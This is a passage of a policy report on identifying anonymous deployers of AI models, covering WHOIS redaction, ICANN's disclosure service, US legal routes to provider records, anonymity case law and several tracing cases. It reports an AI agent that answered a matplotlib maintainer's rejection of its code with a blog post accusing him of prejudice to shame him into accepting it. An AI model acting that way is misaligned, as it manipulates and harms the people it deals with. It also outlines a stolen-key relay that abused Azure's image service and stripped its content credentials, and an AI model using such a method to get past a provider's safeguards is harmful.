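For most of the web's history, the nurse could have looked up the registrant's name herself. ICANN's contracts required registrars to publish each registrant's contact details, and anyone could read them without giving a reason. Trademark lawyers and fraud investigators relied on these records. But spammers could collect the email addresses in bulk, and a stalker could find the home address of someone who had registered a domain for a personal blog.

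Registrars began to sell services that hide customers' details from the public record. With a privacy service, the customer remains the registrant, but the record shows the service's contact details. A proxy service is itself the registrant and licenses the domain name to the customer, so the record shows the service as the holder. Lu, Liu and colleagues note in *From WHOIS to WHOWAS* that registrars used such services to keep customers' details from spammers, marketing firms and online fraudsters.

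The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts the publication of personal data, took full effect on 25 May 2018. Only eight days earlier, ICANN's board had adopted emergency rules that still required registrars to collect registrants' details but let them withhold most of these from the public. The GDPR protects people, not companies, and applies only where there is some link to Europe, but ICANN allowed registrars to redact everyone's details, and many did.

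### How many names disappeared

The best-known measurement comes from *WHOIS Contact Data Availability and Registrant Classification Study* (Aaron, Chapin and colleagues, 2021), which compared the records of 3,000 generic domains, drawn at random in October 2020, with older copies. Before the change, 24.3% of the domains used a privacy or proxy service and the rest showed a registrant. Afterwards, registrars and registries had redacted the records of 57.3%, and privacy or proxy services covered another 29.2%, so Whois did not identify the holders of 86.5% of the domains.

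Some domain holders name themselves on their websites, so the team checked those too. They still could not identify the holders of 51.7% of domains, up from 18% before the change. They also estimated that European law might require redaction for only about 11.5% of domains, a fifth of the number redacted.

Aaron and colleagues work at Interisle Consulting Group. Their study's sponsors included Facebook, Microsoft, the Anti-Phishing Working Group and DomainTools, which sells domain data. Most of the sponsors had a professional interest in seeing the records, but Interisle says they had no influence on the design or findings.

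Lu and colleagues, a university-led team that included staff of Chinese security companies, reached a similar result by a different method. Their paper for NDSS 2021, an academic security conference, analysed 1.2 billion Whois records from 2018 and 2019 that a security company had collected. More than 85% of large registrars and registries redacted European registrants' details at scale, and more than 60% did the same for registrants elsewhere.

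There is less evidence about how much this harmed investigations. The Anti-Phishing Working Group and M3AAWG, two industry groups that fight online abuse, surveyed investigators in 2018 and 2021. Each survey drew a few hundred replies, and most respondents said redaction had slowed their work. However, both groups wanted wider access to Whois data, the respondents were volunteers, and the surveys recorded opinions without counting failed cases. Lu and colleagues found that 69% of 51 security papers that used Whois data had needed fields that registrars now redact. They also mention practitioners who thought the remaining data was good enough for tracing.

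Supporters of redaction can fairly say that the 75.7% figure overstates what the public lost, because it includes records that showed a registrant whether or not the details were true. NORC found in 2010 that fewer than half of records were accurate, even on a lenient test. Careful criminals were already using false names before redaction.

Registrars had understandable reasons for hiding too much. Lu and colleagues discussed the change with ICANN staff and registrars, and concluded that vague instructions and a week's notice had pushed many companies into redacting everything. Redacting was also safer for registrars, because publishing a private person's address by mistake may break the law, while hiding a company's address mostly inconveniences investigators.

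Some European registries have since made company records public again. According to Domain Brief's *Bei der Unterscheidung juristischer Personen bleibt vorerst alles beim Alten*, the German registry has shown company registrants' details since December 2025, because the NIS2 directive requires member states to have non-personal data published. Austria's registry planned to follow in October 2026. ICANN's board told governments in August that its rules for generic domain endings would not change. Publishing company names would help the nurse only a little, because a company in Belize can hold a domain as easily as it can collect payments.

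### ICANN's disclosure pilot

After 2018, anyone who wanted to learn a domain registrant's hidden name had to find the right registrar and send it a disclosure request. On 28 November 2023, ICANN opened a central entry point, the Registration Data Request Service, which passes each request to the registrar. The registrar then decides whether to disclose. Registrars took part voluntarily, and ICANN (2026) published the results of the two-year pilot.

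| | Launch, November 2023 | Peak, February 2025 | End, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating registrars | 56 | 95 | 80 |
| Share of generic domains they managed | 51% | 60% | 46% |

Requesters opened more than 13,700 accounts and looked up over 40,400 domains, but they submitted only about 3,700 requests, or roughly 150 a month. Intellectual property owners sent 32% of the requests and law enforcement sent 16%.

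ICANN reports that registrars approved 26% of requests and denied 55%. Domain Brief's *Warum es kein einheitliches System für Domaindaten gibt* gives 29% and 61%, counting only the 3,337 requests that registrars had closed. The figures agree if ICANN's percentages include the 360 or so requests that were still open. In most of the remaining closed cases, the data was already public.

The median response time from launch to July 2024 was two days for both approvals and denials, but some responses took weeks. Domain Incite reported that average times varied widely. Approvals took 14 days on average in April 2024 and 3.3 days in March 2025, while denials took 42 days in October 2024 and just over a week in March 2025.

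The denial rate is also hard to interpret because it includes some misdirected requests. Tucows, which managed about 10 million domains, left the pilot in March 2025 and said the service made registrars look more obstructive than they were. By then, about 20% of the requests it received were misdirected, often from registrants who wanted help with their own accounts. The system gave Tucows no way to forward them, so they counted as denials. If a fifth of all closed requests were misdirected and counted as denials, removing them would still leave 41 denials for every 29 approvals.

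Tucows disclosed data more often through its own channel, in response to about 61% of 6,216 requests since 2018. In the first three months of 2026, the rate was 80% of 118 requests, according to Tucows's wholesale business, OpenSRS, which credits better education of requesters. Tucows charges regular commercial requesters at least $3,000 a year, which probably also discourages weak requests. It can waive the fee for single-use and non-commercial requesters, such as the nurse.

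Ten more registrars left in June 2025, all belonging to Team Internet or Newfold Digital, and requests fell to 68 that month. Domain Incite estimated that the pilot's first year cost ICANN about $3,200 per successful request, including half the development cost. The cost per request would fall if more people used the service, but requesters have little reason to use it while it doesn't cover more than half of domains.

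In October 2025 ICANN's board extended the service until December 2027. It also declined to adopt an older plan for a larger system that would have handled requests itself. ICANN estimated in 2022 that this system could cost as much as $107 million a year, and OpenSRS says that the expected use did not justify the expense. Governments want ICANN to make participation compulsory for every registrar, according to *Registration Data Issues*, a 2026 briefing for ICANN's committee of governments (the GAC). A new team is revising the plan. Its provisional deadline is January 2027, according to *Cops get special Whois access rights* (Murphy, 2026).

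### A duty to answer, but not to disclose

Since 21 August 2025, all registrars and registries for generic domain endings have had to answer disclosure requests, whether or not they joined the pilot. ICANN's *Registration Data Policy* (2026) requires them to explain on their websites how to submit a request, acknowledge a proper request within two business days, and respond within 30 days after that, barring exceptional circumstances. They must either provide the data or give specific reasons for refusing, including how they weighed the registrant's rights against the requester's interest.

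ICANN enforces the procedure but cannot re-examine the decision. In the first eight months it opened 29 investigations, according to ICANN's *Enforcement of Nonpublic Registration Data Disclosure Request Requirements* (2026). Fifteen companies corrected their published instructions, and three changed how they review and answer requests. A common fault was accepting requests only from the police, which would shut out the nurse.

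ICANN's *Enforcement of Non-Public Registration Data Disclosure Request Obligations* (2026) counts 82 complaints from September 2025 to April 2026. The registrar then provided the requested data in only three of them. Many of the others failed because the complainant did not send ICANN the information it asked for.

Proxy services are the largest gap in the duty. The proxy service is legally the registrant and its details are public, so the registrar has no hidden registrant data to disclose, even though somebody else controls the site. ICANN's *Disclosure Request Obligations* (2026) reports that about 27% of complaints were closed for this reason. ICANN's board has adopted recommendations that would cover proxy customers, but ICANN has not yet implemented them. For the 144 nudify sites with hidden registration data, the nurse's right to a reasoned answer about the operator's name may therefore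 depend on whether the operator used a proxy service.

In May 2026 ICANN added a 24-hour deadline for responding to urgent police requests involving threats to life, serious injury, critical infrastructure or child exploitation. The deadline has no effect yet because ICANN has no way to confirm that a requester is a police officer. CircleID's *ICANN to Test FBI and INTERPOL Authentication Systems* reports that tests of existing police log-in systems would begin in December 2026, without live requests. Even if a requester were confirmed as police, the registrar would decide whether to disclose the registrant's identity.

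### Legal routes to a provider's records

Model providers and compute providers have no shared request service like ICANN's, so anyone tracing their customers has to use ordinary legal procedures. US law matters most because many of the largest providers are American. The main statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, limits what companies that carry or store communications for the public may disclose. It is debatable how far the act covers prompts sent to a model, but some providers, such as OpenAI, follow its distinction between the content of communications and other customer records. OpenAI asks US police for a warrant before disclosing the content of chats.

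| Route in US law | Who can use it | What it requires | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request to the provider | Anyone | The provider's agreement, within the limits of the law | Perhaps a ban on the account, seldom a name |
| Criminal subpoena | Police and prosecutors | Relevance to an investigation, usually without a judge's approval | Name, address, payment details, connection times and internet addresses |
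| Search warrant | Police and prosecutors | A judge who finds probable cause | The same records, plus prompts and outputs |
| Suit against an unnamed defendant | The person harmed | A credible claim and the court's permission to subpoena the provider early | Name and account records |
| Copyright subpoena | A copyright owner | A takedown notice and a sworn statement of purpose, filed with a court clerk | Information that identifies the alleged infringer |
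| Emergency request | Police | The provider's good-faith belief that someone faces death or serious injury | Whatever the provider agrees to release |
| Cross-border request | Foreign authorities | A treaty request, or an order under a special agreement | Records or content, sometimes after many months |

The information investigators can get with a criminal subpoena closely matches a basic KYC file. The statute lists the customer's name, address, length of service, payment source and assigned internet addresses. It does not list a passport scan or a selfie, so investigators would probably need a court order for those. To get one, they must present specific facts showing that the records matter to the investigation. This division is sensible because police seldom need these images to find the customer.

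US authorities can also require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek a subpoena or a warrant. This could have helped the headteacher whose complaint reached the police five days before OpenAI's log entry expired. Police abroad can ask for records to be preserved in a similar way through the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, if both countries belong to it.

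The nurse cannot send such an order herself. If she sues, she names the defendant as "John Doe", explains her claim to a judge, and asks for permission to subpoena the provider. Courts usually want the provider to notify the customer before disclosing anything, so that the customer can object. Even if the judge gives permission, US courts have generally refused to let private litigants subpoena the content of stored communications from a provider. She might get the account holder's name but not the uploaded photograph or the log that proves what the customer did with it. English courts can order similar disclosure, through a Norwich Pharmacal order, from a company that has become mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing.

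A copyright subpoena is cheaper because it doesn't require a lawsuit or, at first, a judge. If the nurse took the holiday photograph herself, she normally owns the copyright, and the sexual image is an altered copy of her work. She could send the site's host a takedown notice and ask a court clerk for a subpoena to identify the operator. But she would have to swear that she would use the name only to protect her copyright, which is awkward if her real complaint is sexual abuse. If a friend took the picture, the friend would have to apply. An American appeals court ruled in 2003 that these subpoenas do not apply to companies that only carry internet traffic, so she could not use one to make a home internet provider identify a customer.

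Emergency requests are quick because the provider decides without waiting for a court. They are also easy to abuse. In 2021, criminals posing as police used forged emergency requests to get customer data from Apple and Meta. ICANN's slow work on police log-ins is meant to prevent the same problem. Enom, another Tucows business, has argued that the deadline for an urgent request should start only after the requester's identity has been confirmed.

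Foreign police traditionally send a treaty request through their own government to the US Justice Department, which takes it to an American court. Since October 2022, British authorities investigating serious crime have had the faster option of sending orders straight to American companies, though they cannot target people in the United States. A fake picture of a headteacher might not lead to a charge serious enough to qualify.

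Since August 2026, the EU's e-evidence regulation has let authorities in one member state order records directly from a service provider's representative in another, normally within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. The regulation expressly covers domain registrars and their privacy and proxy services, so an EU prosecutor in a criminal case can seek the proxy customer's name, which ICANN's duty doesn't cover. The nurse would still have to persuade a prosecutor to open a case.

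OpenAI publishes counts of government requests for its users' data, but the counts do not show how often the name on an account belonged to the person who wrote the prompts. Lawmakers would also need that figure to estimate the benefit of identity checks.

### The right to speak anonymously

Making it quick to identify anonymous speakers also helps people who want to punish their critics. The US Supreme Court addressed this risk in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Ohio had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 under a law against unsigned election leaflets, because she handed out leaflets opposing a school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The Court struck down the law as applied to her, holding that the First Amendment protects an author's choice to remain anonymous and that Ohio could pursue fraud and libel directly without banning all unsigned leaflets.

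A KYC duty would not stop anyone from publishing unsigned work, because the name would stay in the provider's files. In *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999), the Supreme Court drew a similar distinction when it struck down a Colorado rule that made people collecting petition signatures wear name badges. It was much more comfortable with the sworn statement they filed with the state afterwards, since nobody could use it to harass them while they were collecting signatures. The comparison favours sealed identity records, but it is limited because a petition is a single public act, while a chatbot account can hold years of private questions.

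State courts have developed tests for deciding when to disclose an anonymous person's name. The best known comes from *Dendrite v. Doe*, a 2001 New Jersey appeal. Dendrite, a software company, wanted to identify someone who had accused it on a Yahoo message board of changing its accounting to improve its earnings. The court said that the plaintiff in such a case must try to notify the anonymous poster, quote the exact statements it objects to, and produce evidence for each part of its claim. The judge must then weigh the strength of the case and the need for the name against the poster's right to anonymity. Dendrite lost because it had not shown that the posts harmed it. Other courts have adopted variations, some of them easier to satisfy.

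The nurse would probably pass the New Jersey test. She has the picture, she can show that it is fake and she did not consent, and the operator sells a service that has little to do with expressing an opinion. A mayor trying to identify someone who mocked him with a video model would have a much harder time. Notifying the user matters in both cases, because a provider has only a modest incentive to spend money defending a customer it barely knows.

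Most of these protections don't apply to copyright subpoenas unless someone objects. In 2020 a company used one to seek the identity of an anonymous Twitter user who had posted photographs while mocking a wealthy financier. Twitter objected, which a smaller platform might not have done, and in 2022 a federal judge in California refused to enforce the subpoena. The judge found that the posts were fair use of the photographs and that the user's interest in anonymity outweighed the copyright claim.

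Police requests raise a different worry, because a log-in system can verify that an officer is genuine but not that the law being enforced is just, and INTERPOL has members with nearly every kind of government. A registrar's freedom to refuse requests frustrates the nurse, but it also protects a dissident who has registered a website. In ICANN's *GNSO NCSG Wrap Up Session* (2026), noncommercial members discussed the human rights consequences of getting police authentication wrong. The GNSO, ICANN's policy body for generic domain endings, has told the team revising the access system to consider the effect on human rights.

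### What a workable channel needs

A good disclosure channel for model and compute providers would start by preserving the records. If providers only had to meet ICANN's deadlines, a request about the headteacher's picture sent on 28 March could go unanswered until the end of April, nearly four weeks after the log entry expired. A provider could instead freeze any matching records within a day, without telling the requester whether it had found anything. This wouldn't reveal anyone's identity, so the provider could do it for anyone who describes the output, gives the date and has a plausible reason. It would then have time to examine the request properly.

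Disclosure requests must also reach the company that knows the customer. In the domain market, that company is the proxy service. The GNSO's *RDRS Standing Committee Findings Report* (2025), which reviewed ICANN's pilot, proposed further policy work on proxy services. For models, the company is an authorised reseller or app. A provider that receives a request about a reseller's account should have to pass it on with the same deadline and, if the law allows, tell the requester that it has done so. Otherwise the requester has to start again with a company she may not be able to find.

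If deployers have to verify their identity, the people requesting it should too. But a system built only for police and trademark lawyers would exclude most victims. GNSO's committee recommended verifying particular groups, starting with law enforcement, and decided against requiring accreditation for everyone. CircleID's *Project Jake* describes a voluntary alternative in which registrars give validated groups different levels of access under standard agreements. Someone with a single complaint could show identification and sign a statement under penalty of perjury.

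Refusals to disclose an identity need outside review, which ICANN's system lacks. Courts can provide it, but a civil suit costs far more than most victims can pay, so a regulator or a small tribunal would have to hear ordinary cases. That body could use a version of the *Dendrite* test, with notice to the account holder and perhaps 14 days to object. Police would need a way to delay the notice if it would lead a suspect to destroy evidence.

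The reviewer would also have to decide who receives the name. A stalker can pose as a victim and submit a picture he made himself, so sending a home address straight to the requester is dangerous. The provider could instead give the name to the court or the police, who would serve papers on the account holder or question them. The nurse could then pursue her case without learning where the operator lives, as long as the court or the police have the staff to act on the name.

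## Cases in which anonymous deployers were pursued

Between 2024 and 2026, a software company, a city attorney, several newsrooms, a volunteer programmer and federal prosecutors each pursued people who had put AI models to harmful use. Some learned names within months. As far as published accounts show, none of those names came from an identity document collected by a model provider.

### Stolen keys at Microsoft

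In late July 2024 Microsoft found that somebody was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images on the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. Thieves had taken the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the thieves had built a service around the keys. A user typed a description of a picture into a program called de3u, which sent the request to a relay server. The server added a stolen key and passed the request to Microsoft through a Cloudflare connection. It saved a copy of the finished picture on an Amazon computer in Virginia, then sent the picture to the user. Microsoft had attached Content Credentials naming its service, but the group's software could replace them with its own data.

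Microsoft's customer records did not help identify these users. Azure already requires every customer to give an accurate name, location and contact details, but the details on these accounts belonged to the companies whose keys had been stolen. A passport check at sign-up would only have verified those companies' identities more reliably.

On 19 December 2024 Microsoft sued ten "John Does" in a federal court in Virginia. CyberScoop reports that Microsoft could then identify them only by the websites and tools they used. Microsoft argued that the court had jurisdiction partly because the group used .org and .net domains, whose registries operate from Virginia. The judge allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation, and the court papers became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024).

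Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the publicity led people on channels that Microsoft was watching to guess who the John Does were. One anonymous poster said that a member called "Fiz" had let a real first name slip on Git and Replit, which programmers use to store and share code, and another post linked to a LinkedIn profile with the same first name. Suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other, and a tip about someone called "Drago" arrived the morning after the court papers became public. Some people also published the lawyers' personal details and photographs, which is a risk for anyone who signs such a complaint.

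On 27 February, ten weeks after suing and seven months after the first clue, Microsoft named Fiz, Drago and two others, who it said were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft credits its own investigation and "discovery", the evidence a court lets a party demand, but doesn't say which company supplied what. Fiz's slip is the only lead that outsiders can follow, and Microsoft may have had better ones.

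Microsoft's amended complaint named four people who had allegedly built or run the service. Four customers accused of using the service to make abusive images still appeared only under their aliases. Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals, but no judgment or arrest appears to have become public since.

An identity check would probably have been most useful on the Amazon account that stored the pictures. If a member of the group had opened that account, the check would have let Microsoft get a verified name with its first subpoena. But Microsoft also found what looked like stolen Google credentials, so the group may well have stolen the Amazon account too.

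### The operators of nudify sites

San Francisco's lawsuit started when two lawyers in City Attorney David Chiu's office read an article about teenage girls targeted with AI-made pornography. Chiu told Mantzarlis that they texted him that weekend to ask whether they could investigate. On 15 August 2024 the office sued the owners of 16 of the most visited nudify sites, as announced in San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024). Tech Policy Press' *People of the State of California v. Sol Ecom, Et Al* (2024) lists the defendants as five companies, one individual and placeholders for up to 50 people the city could not yet name.

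Seven months later, in March 2025, the city amended its complaint to identify previously unknown owners of some of the largest sites. The defendants listed in the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) include five names missing from the first list. Four are individuals and one is a company whose name ends in OÜ, the Estonian equivalent of Ltd. The announcement does not explain how the city found them.

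The first result came on 30 May 2025, when a judge approved a settlement with Briver LLC, a company accused of running two of the sites. Briver agreed to a permanent ban on operating such sites and a $100,000 penalty. One of the individuals later settled as well.

The city expected to win default judgments against three defendants, Itai Tech, Defirex and CodeBionic Labs, all of which have registered company names. A KYC check that produced those names would have left the city in the same position unless it also identified the people who owned the companies.

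The city had more success taking the sites down than reaching their owners. When the suit began, Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, expected foreign defendants to be hard to reach, but thought the city might still win by default and then get orders affecting domain registrars (Fortune, 2024). Some registrars and registries cooperated without waiting for a default judgment. Ten sites were offline or blocked in California by June 2025, and 11 by February 2026. Tate (2026) reports that Chiu's office also sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters in July 2026 over 13 apps in their stores.

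Identity checks by model providers would not have helped the city much, since Chiu's office blames free, open-source models that operators train further on pornography. Checks by the companies that host the sites could have saved some of the seven months. The city could have subpoenaed each site's host on the day it sued, and a host that had already identified its customers' beneficial owners could have named them.

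Journalists have also named people behind such sites, though they have no power to demand records. In early 2024 *The Guardian* linked Clothoff to two people in Belarus, one of whom denied any connection, and followed its payments to a company registered in London. Bellingcat published its work on the disguised sales later that year. Neither investigation led quickly to a court case against the people running the site, and Clothoff stayed online.

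MrDeepfakes was the best-known site for sharing deepfake pornography. In May 2025 CBC News, Bellingcat and two Danish news organisations linked it to a hospital pharmacist near Toronto, partly by matching usernames and email addresses in leaked databases. The site, which opened in 2018, had closed days before the reports appeared, with a notice that an important service provider had withdrawn permanently. Leaked databases are an awkward source because they are stolen and expose many innocent people. They were useful here because the person running the site had hidden it carefully but had been less careful when signing up elsewhere. Investigators should therefore search for an operator's oldest usernames, which often date from before the person had anything to hide.

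### An agent with no known owner

In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. The proposal was clearly the work of an AI, and Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed it. The agent then replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh called the post an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, in an account that the AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces.

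The first clue was a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on the account's profile. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, recognised them as typical of OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents. Anybody can download OpenClaw, so the emoji did not identify the deployer.

The operator came forward anonymously within about a week. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. The agent had run on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator had switched it between several AI models. The incident database still lists the deployer as unknown.

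Several companies probably had the means to identify the operator. GitHub, the site matplotlib's developers use, had the account's email address and connection records. If the operator used commercial models, each provider would have seen only part of the agent's activity, but the provider whose model wrote the blog post could have matched the text to an account. If it kept logs for 30 days, it could have done so until about 13 March.

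Shambaugh would have needed a lawsuit and a subpoena to use any of these records, and he appears not to have sued. A judge applying something like the New Jersey test would have asked which statements in the post were false and what harm they had done. A claim over an angry article about rejected code might not have passed.

A KYC requirement for the model API would probably have made the operator's real name available in this case, but only to someone with a court's permission. It would have added little to existing records if the operator had paid with an ordinary bank card.

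### The first conviction under the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a US federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. On 7 April 2026 James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to that offence, to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The Justice Department believes it was the first conviction under the Act. The judge had not set a sentencing date when The Washington Times (2026) reported the plea.

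Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that he used them to make more than 700 illicit images to post to a website devoted to child sexual abuse material. Anyone tracing one of those images would have had to work out which of about 125 tools had produced it.

The police probably had an easier way to identify Strahler. He also harassed his victims, who included former partners, with phone calls, voicemails and text messages. People who recognise a voice can give the police a suspect, and AI tools on the suspect's phone then help to tie him to the pictures. If all two dozen platforms had checked his passport, prosecutors would have had more evidence, but they would not have needed it to identify him.

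That makes the case a poor guide to harder ones. Michigan Public also reports that experts find such prosecutions increasingly difficult. If a stranger makes one picture and posts it from a new account, the police have no voice to recognise and no reason to search any particular phone.

### What a KYC duty would have added

The table compares what revealed the deployer's name in each case with what an identity check might have revealed. The last two columns are estimates, since nobody can know how the deployers would have responded to a check.

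| Case | What led to a name | Time taken | KYC duty on the model API | KYC duty on computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen Azure keys | Microsoft's investigation and court-ordered evidence; members' slips and tips also became public | 7 months from the first clue | No; it would have named the victims of the theft | Perhaps, if a member opened the Amazon account |
| San Francisco's nudify sites | Not published | 7 months from the lawsuit, for the hidden owners | No, where the site ran an open-weight model | Probably sooner, if hosts had to find the beneficial owners |
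| MrDeepfakes | Usernames and email addresses in leaked data | 7 years from the site's launch | No; the site mainly shared finished videos | Perhaps, but not if the duty covered only AI chips |
| Matplotlib agent | Nothing; the operator is still anonymous | No name yet | Probably, with a subpoena and a commercial model | Perhaps, if the virtual machine was rented |
| Strahler | Probably his victims, who knew him | Under 11 months from the Act's signing to the plea | Yes, but no sooner | No |

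In the cases that involve a website, a know-your-customer duty works better on providers of computing power than on providers of the model API. A website needs continuous hosting, so its host has an ongoing customer to check.

The two duties would also have helped some people sooner than others. San Francisco had lawyers and knew which sites it was suing, so it could have demanded a host's records as soon as it filed suit. Shambaugh had neither a lawsuit nor the name of a model provider, so a verified record would have been no use to him.

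### Cases that never reach the public

Published cases over-represent deployers who were caught, which can make deployers seem more careless than they are. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 1,000 anonymous deployers are careless, and that investigators catch 30% of the careless ones and 1% of the careful ones. They would catch 30 careless deployers and 9 careful ones. A reader of those 39 cases might conclude that about three quarters of deployers are careless, when the true share is one in ten.

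This bias toward solved cases could mislead a lawmaker in either direction. Investigators in the published cases usually found a name without a KYC duty, so the duty looks less useful than it might be in the cases they failed to solve. But the published cases could also make the duty look more useful than it would be. People who leave their first name in public code are also the most likely to give a cloud company their real name, while the careful majority might use someone else's passport.

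The cases also over-represent harms that attract powerful investigators. Microsoft could pay lawyers and outside investigators for months, and San Francisco chose 16 of the busiest sites in the world. Neither would probably have taken up the case of a nurse whose picture came from a small site.

A few authorities have reported seizing websites without publicly identifying the owners. On 14 September 2026, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced that it had seized, under a court order, 12 sites that had used the faces and bodies of about 1,200 people (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). Lane (2026), in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, reports that the investigation began when a woman complained that she had found images of herself. Prosecutors had not charged anyone. The district attorney, Alvin Bragg, said that many more such sites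 were still running and that the people hosting the content might be a good starting point. Federal prosecutors had seized other deepfake sites three months earlier, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

Seizures become public, but when police close a complaint for lack of a suspect, usually only the victim hears about it. To measure how often tracing fails, and how often a verified account would have made it succeed, someone would have to take a random sample of complaints, including closed ones, and follow each as far as the records go.

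## Reporting abuse to the companies in between

After the police close a complaint, the victim can still write to the companies that supply the deployer. Those companies can cut off a customer without knowing who the customer is, and a good report sometimes leads them to ask for identity documents they didn't request at sign-up.

### Where a report goes

The nurse could report the nudify site to its registrar, its delivery company and its host. Each company has to decide whether the site is its customer, whether the evidence is good enough, and whether the site breaks its rules. The company may then do nothing, forward the report, warn the customer or suspend the service.

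A registrar can only switch off the whole domain name, along with any email addresses that use it. A host can shut down the server, which stops the site until the operator rents another server. If a delivery company such as Cloudflare drops the site, the site keeps running on the host's machine. A model provider can ban the account that sent a request, and a compute provider can close the account that rents the machine.

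Forwarding a report can endanger the person who sent it. In *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* (2016), Çetin, Hanif Jhaveri and colleagues describe reporting hacked websites to Cloudflare, which passed the reports to the sites' owners and hosts. That helps an owner who doesn't know the site was hacked, but it would send the nurse's complaint to the person she is complaining about. Before reporting, she should find out whether the company forwards reports and whether it will leave out her name.

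Suspending an account can also hinder tracing, because an operator who loses a server knows that someone has complained and may delete any records they can still access. If the nurse plans to sue, her lawyer should ask the host to preserve the account records before anyone asks it to close the account.

### Experiments with abuse reports

The best evidence on whether reports work comes from hacked websites that spread malware. Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, used reports that the public had sent to the anti-malware non-profit StopBadware over two months in late 2011. A day after a detailed notice went out, 32% of the sites were clean, compared with 13% of sites that got no notice. After 16 days the figures were 62% and 45%. Notices that barely described the malware had about the same effect as no notice, and a second notice from another source didn't help.

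Industry guidance recommends that hosts consider who sent a report as well as its contents. Çetin and colleagues tested whether the sender matters. Between December 2014 and February 2015 they drew a random sample of 486 pages infected by Asprox, a network of hijacked computers. They randomly assigned each page to be reported from a Gmail address, by Delft University of Technology, by StopBadware, or not at all. Every report included the page's address, the server's IP address, the time of detection and a detailed description of the malware. They then checked the pages for 16 days. The attackers changed their methods partway through, so the results fall into two campaigns.

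| Sender of the report | Clean after 16 days, first campaign | Clean after 16 days, second campaign |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 35% of 17 pages | 26% of 229 |
| Individual with a Gmail address | 70% of 23 | 49% of 57 |
| University | 65% of 17 | 44% of 61 |
| StopBadware | 81% of 20 | 48% of 62 |

Reports clearly helped, but the differences between senders were small enough to be due to chance. With about 20 pages per sender, the first campaign could easily have missed a moderate advantage for StopBadware. In the larger second campaign, though, the Gmail address did just as well, so the nurse may not be at a disadvantage for having no organisation behind her.

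These results probably overstate what she could achieve. The owner of a hacked site is a victim too and usually wants the malware gone, while the operator of a nudify site wants to stay online. Only a supplier can stop that operator, and it has to act against a paying customer.

A later trial, published by Çetin and other colleagues in 2019, tested what happens when the company in between uses its power to disconnect people. Some customers of a Dutch internet provider had cameras and other devices infected with malware. Emailing these customers had no measurable effect. When the provider instead restricted their connections and showed them instructions for removing the malware, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days.

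There is less evidence that reports improve a company's general conduct. Vasek, Weeden and Moore (2016), in *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers*, followed malware addresses that StopBadware shared in bulk with hosts that asked for them. The hosts cleaned up the listed addresses, but over the long term some got better at cleaning up and others got worse. The study was observational, so other changes at the hosts may explain part of the pattern.

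### What to put in a report

An abuse report has to let the company receiving it see the abuse. In ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026), a staff member describes harmful pages that load only under certain conditions, or that redirect some visitors to a harmless page. A registrar that opens the link and sees a blank page may conclude in good faith that nothing is wrong. The reporter should give the exact link, the date and time, the country and type of device, and screenshots of each step.

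To report the nudify site, the nurse could send its web address, screenshots of the page offering the service, and a short statement that she never consented. The company doesn't need the sexual picture to see what the site sells. A model provider needs different evidence, because its staff have to search the logs. Someone reporting a scam letter should, before the logs expire, send the full text and the earliest date they can prove.

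### From an abuse contact to a duty to act

ICANN's contract with registrars is the oldest large-scale attempt to make companies respond to abuse reports from strangers. The 2013 version required every registrar to publish an abuse contact and to take reasonable and prompt steps to investigate and respond appropriately to reports. It didn't define an appropriate response, so a registrar could investigate a report, reply to it and leave the domain name active.

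Amendments that took effect on 5 April 2024 went further by requiring registrars to promptly take steps to stop or disrupt DNS abuse when they have actionable evidence that someone is using a domain name for it. Registries have a similar duty. In CircleID's *Mitigating DNS Abuse and Safeguarding the Internet* (2023), the chair of the registrars' group called this a baseline obligation and said the aim was to make it "crystal clear" that companies must act.

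DNS abuse has a narrow meaning in these contracts. ICANN's *New Report* (2024) lists malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), phishing, pharming (secretly sending visitors to a fake site) and spam that delivers any of these. The list doesn't include nudify sites, fake videos of a headteacher or shops selling counterfeit shoes. An AI-written email that leads to a fake bank page does count, because the definition depends on what the domain name is used for, not how the message was written.

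The definition is narrow because ICANN's bylaws forbid it to regulate content on websites. The rule makes sense because ICANN coordinates names for the whole world, and if it could order registrars to remove content, governments would press it to remove whatever they disliked. But the narrow definition means that victims of most harmful content have to rely on the older and weaker duty to investigate and respond.

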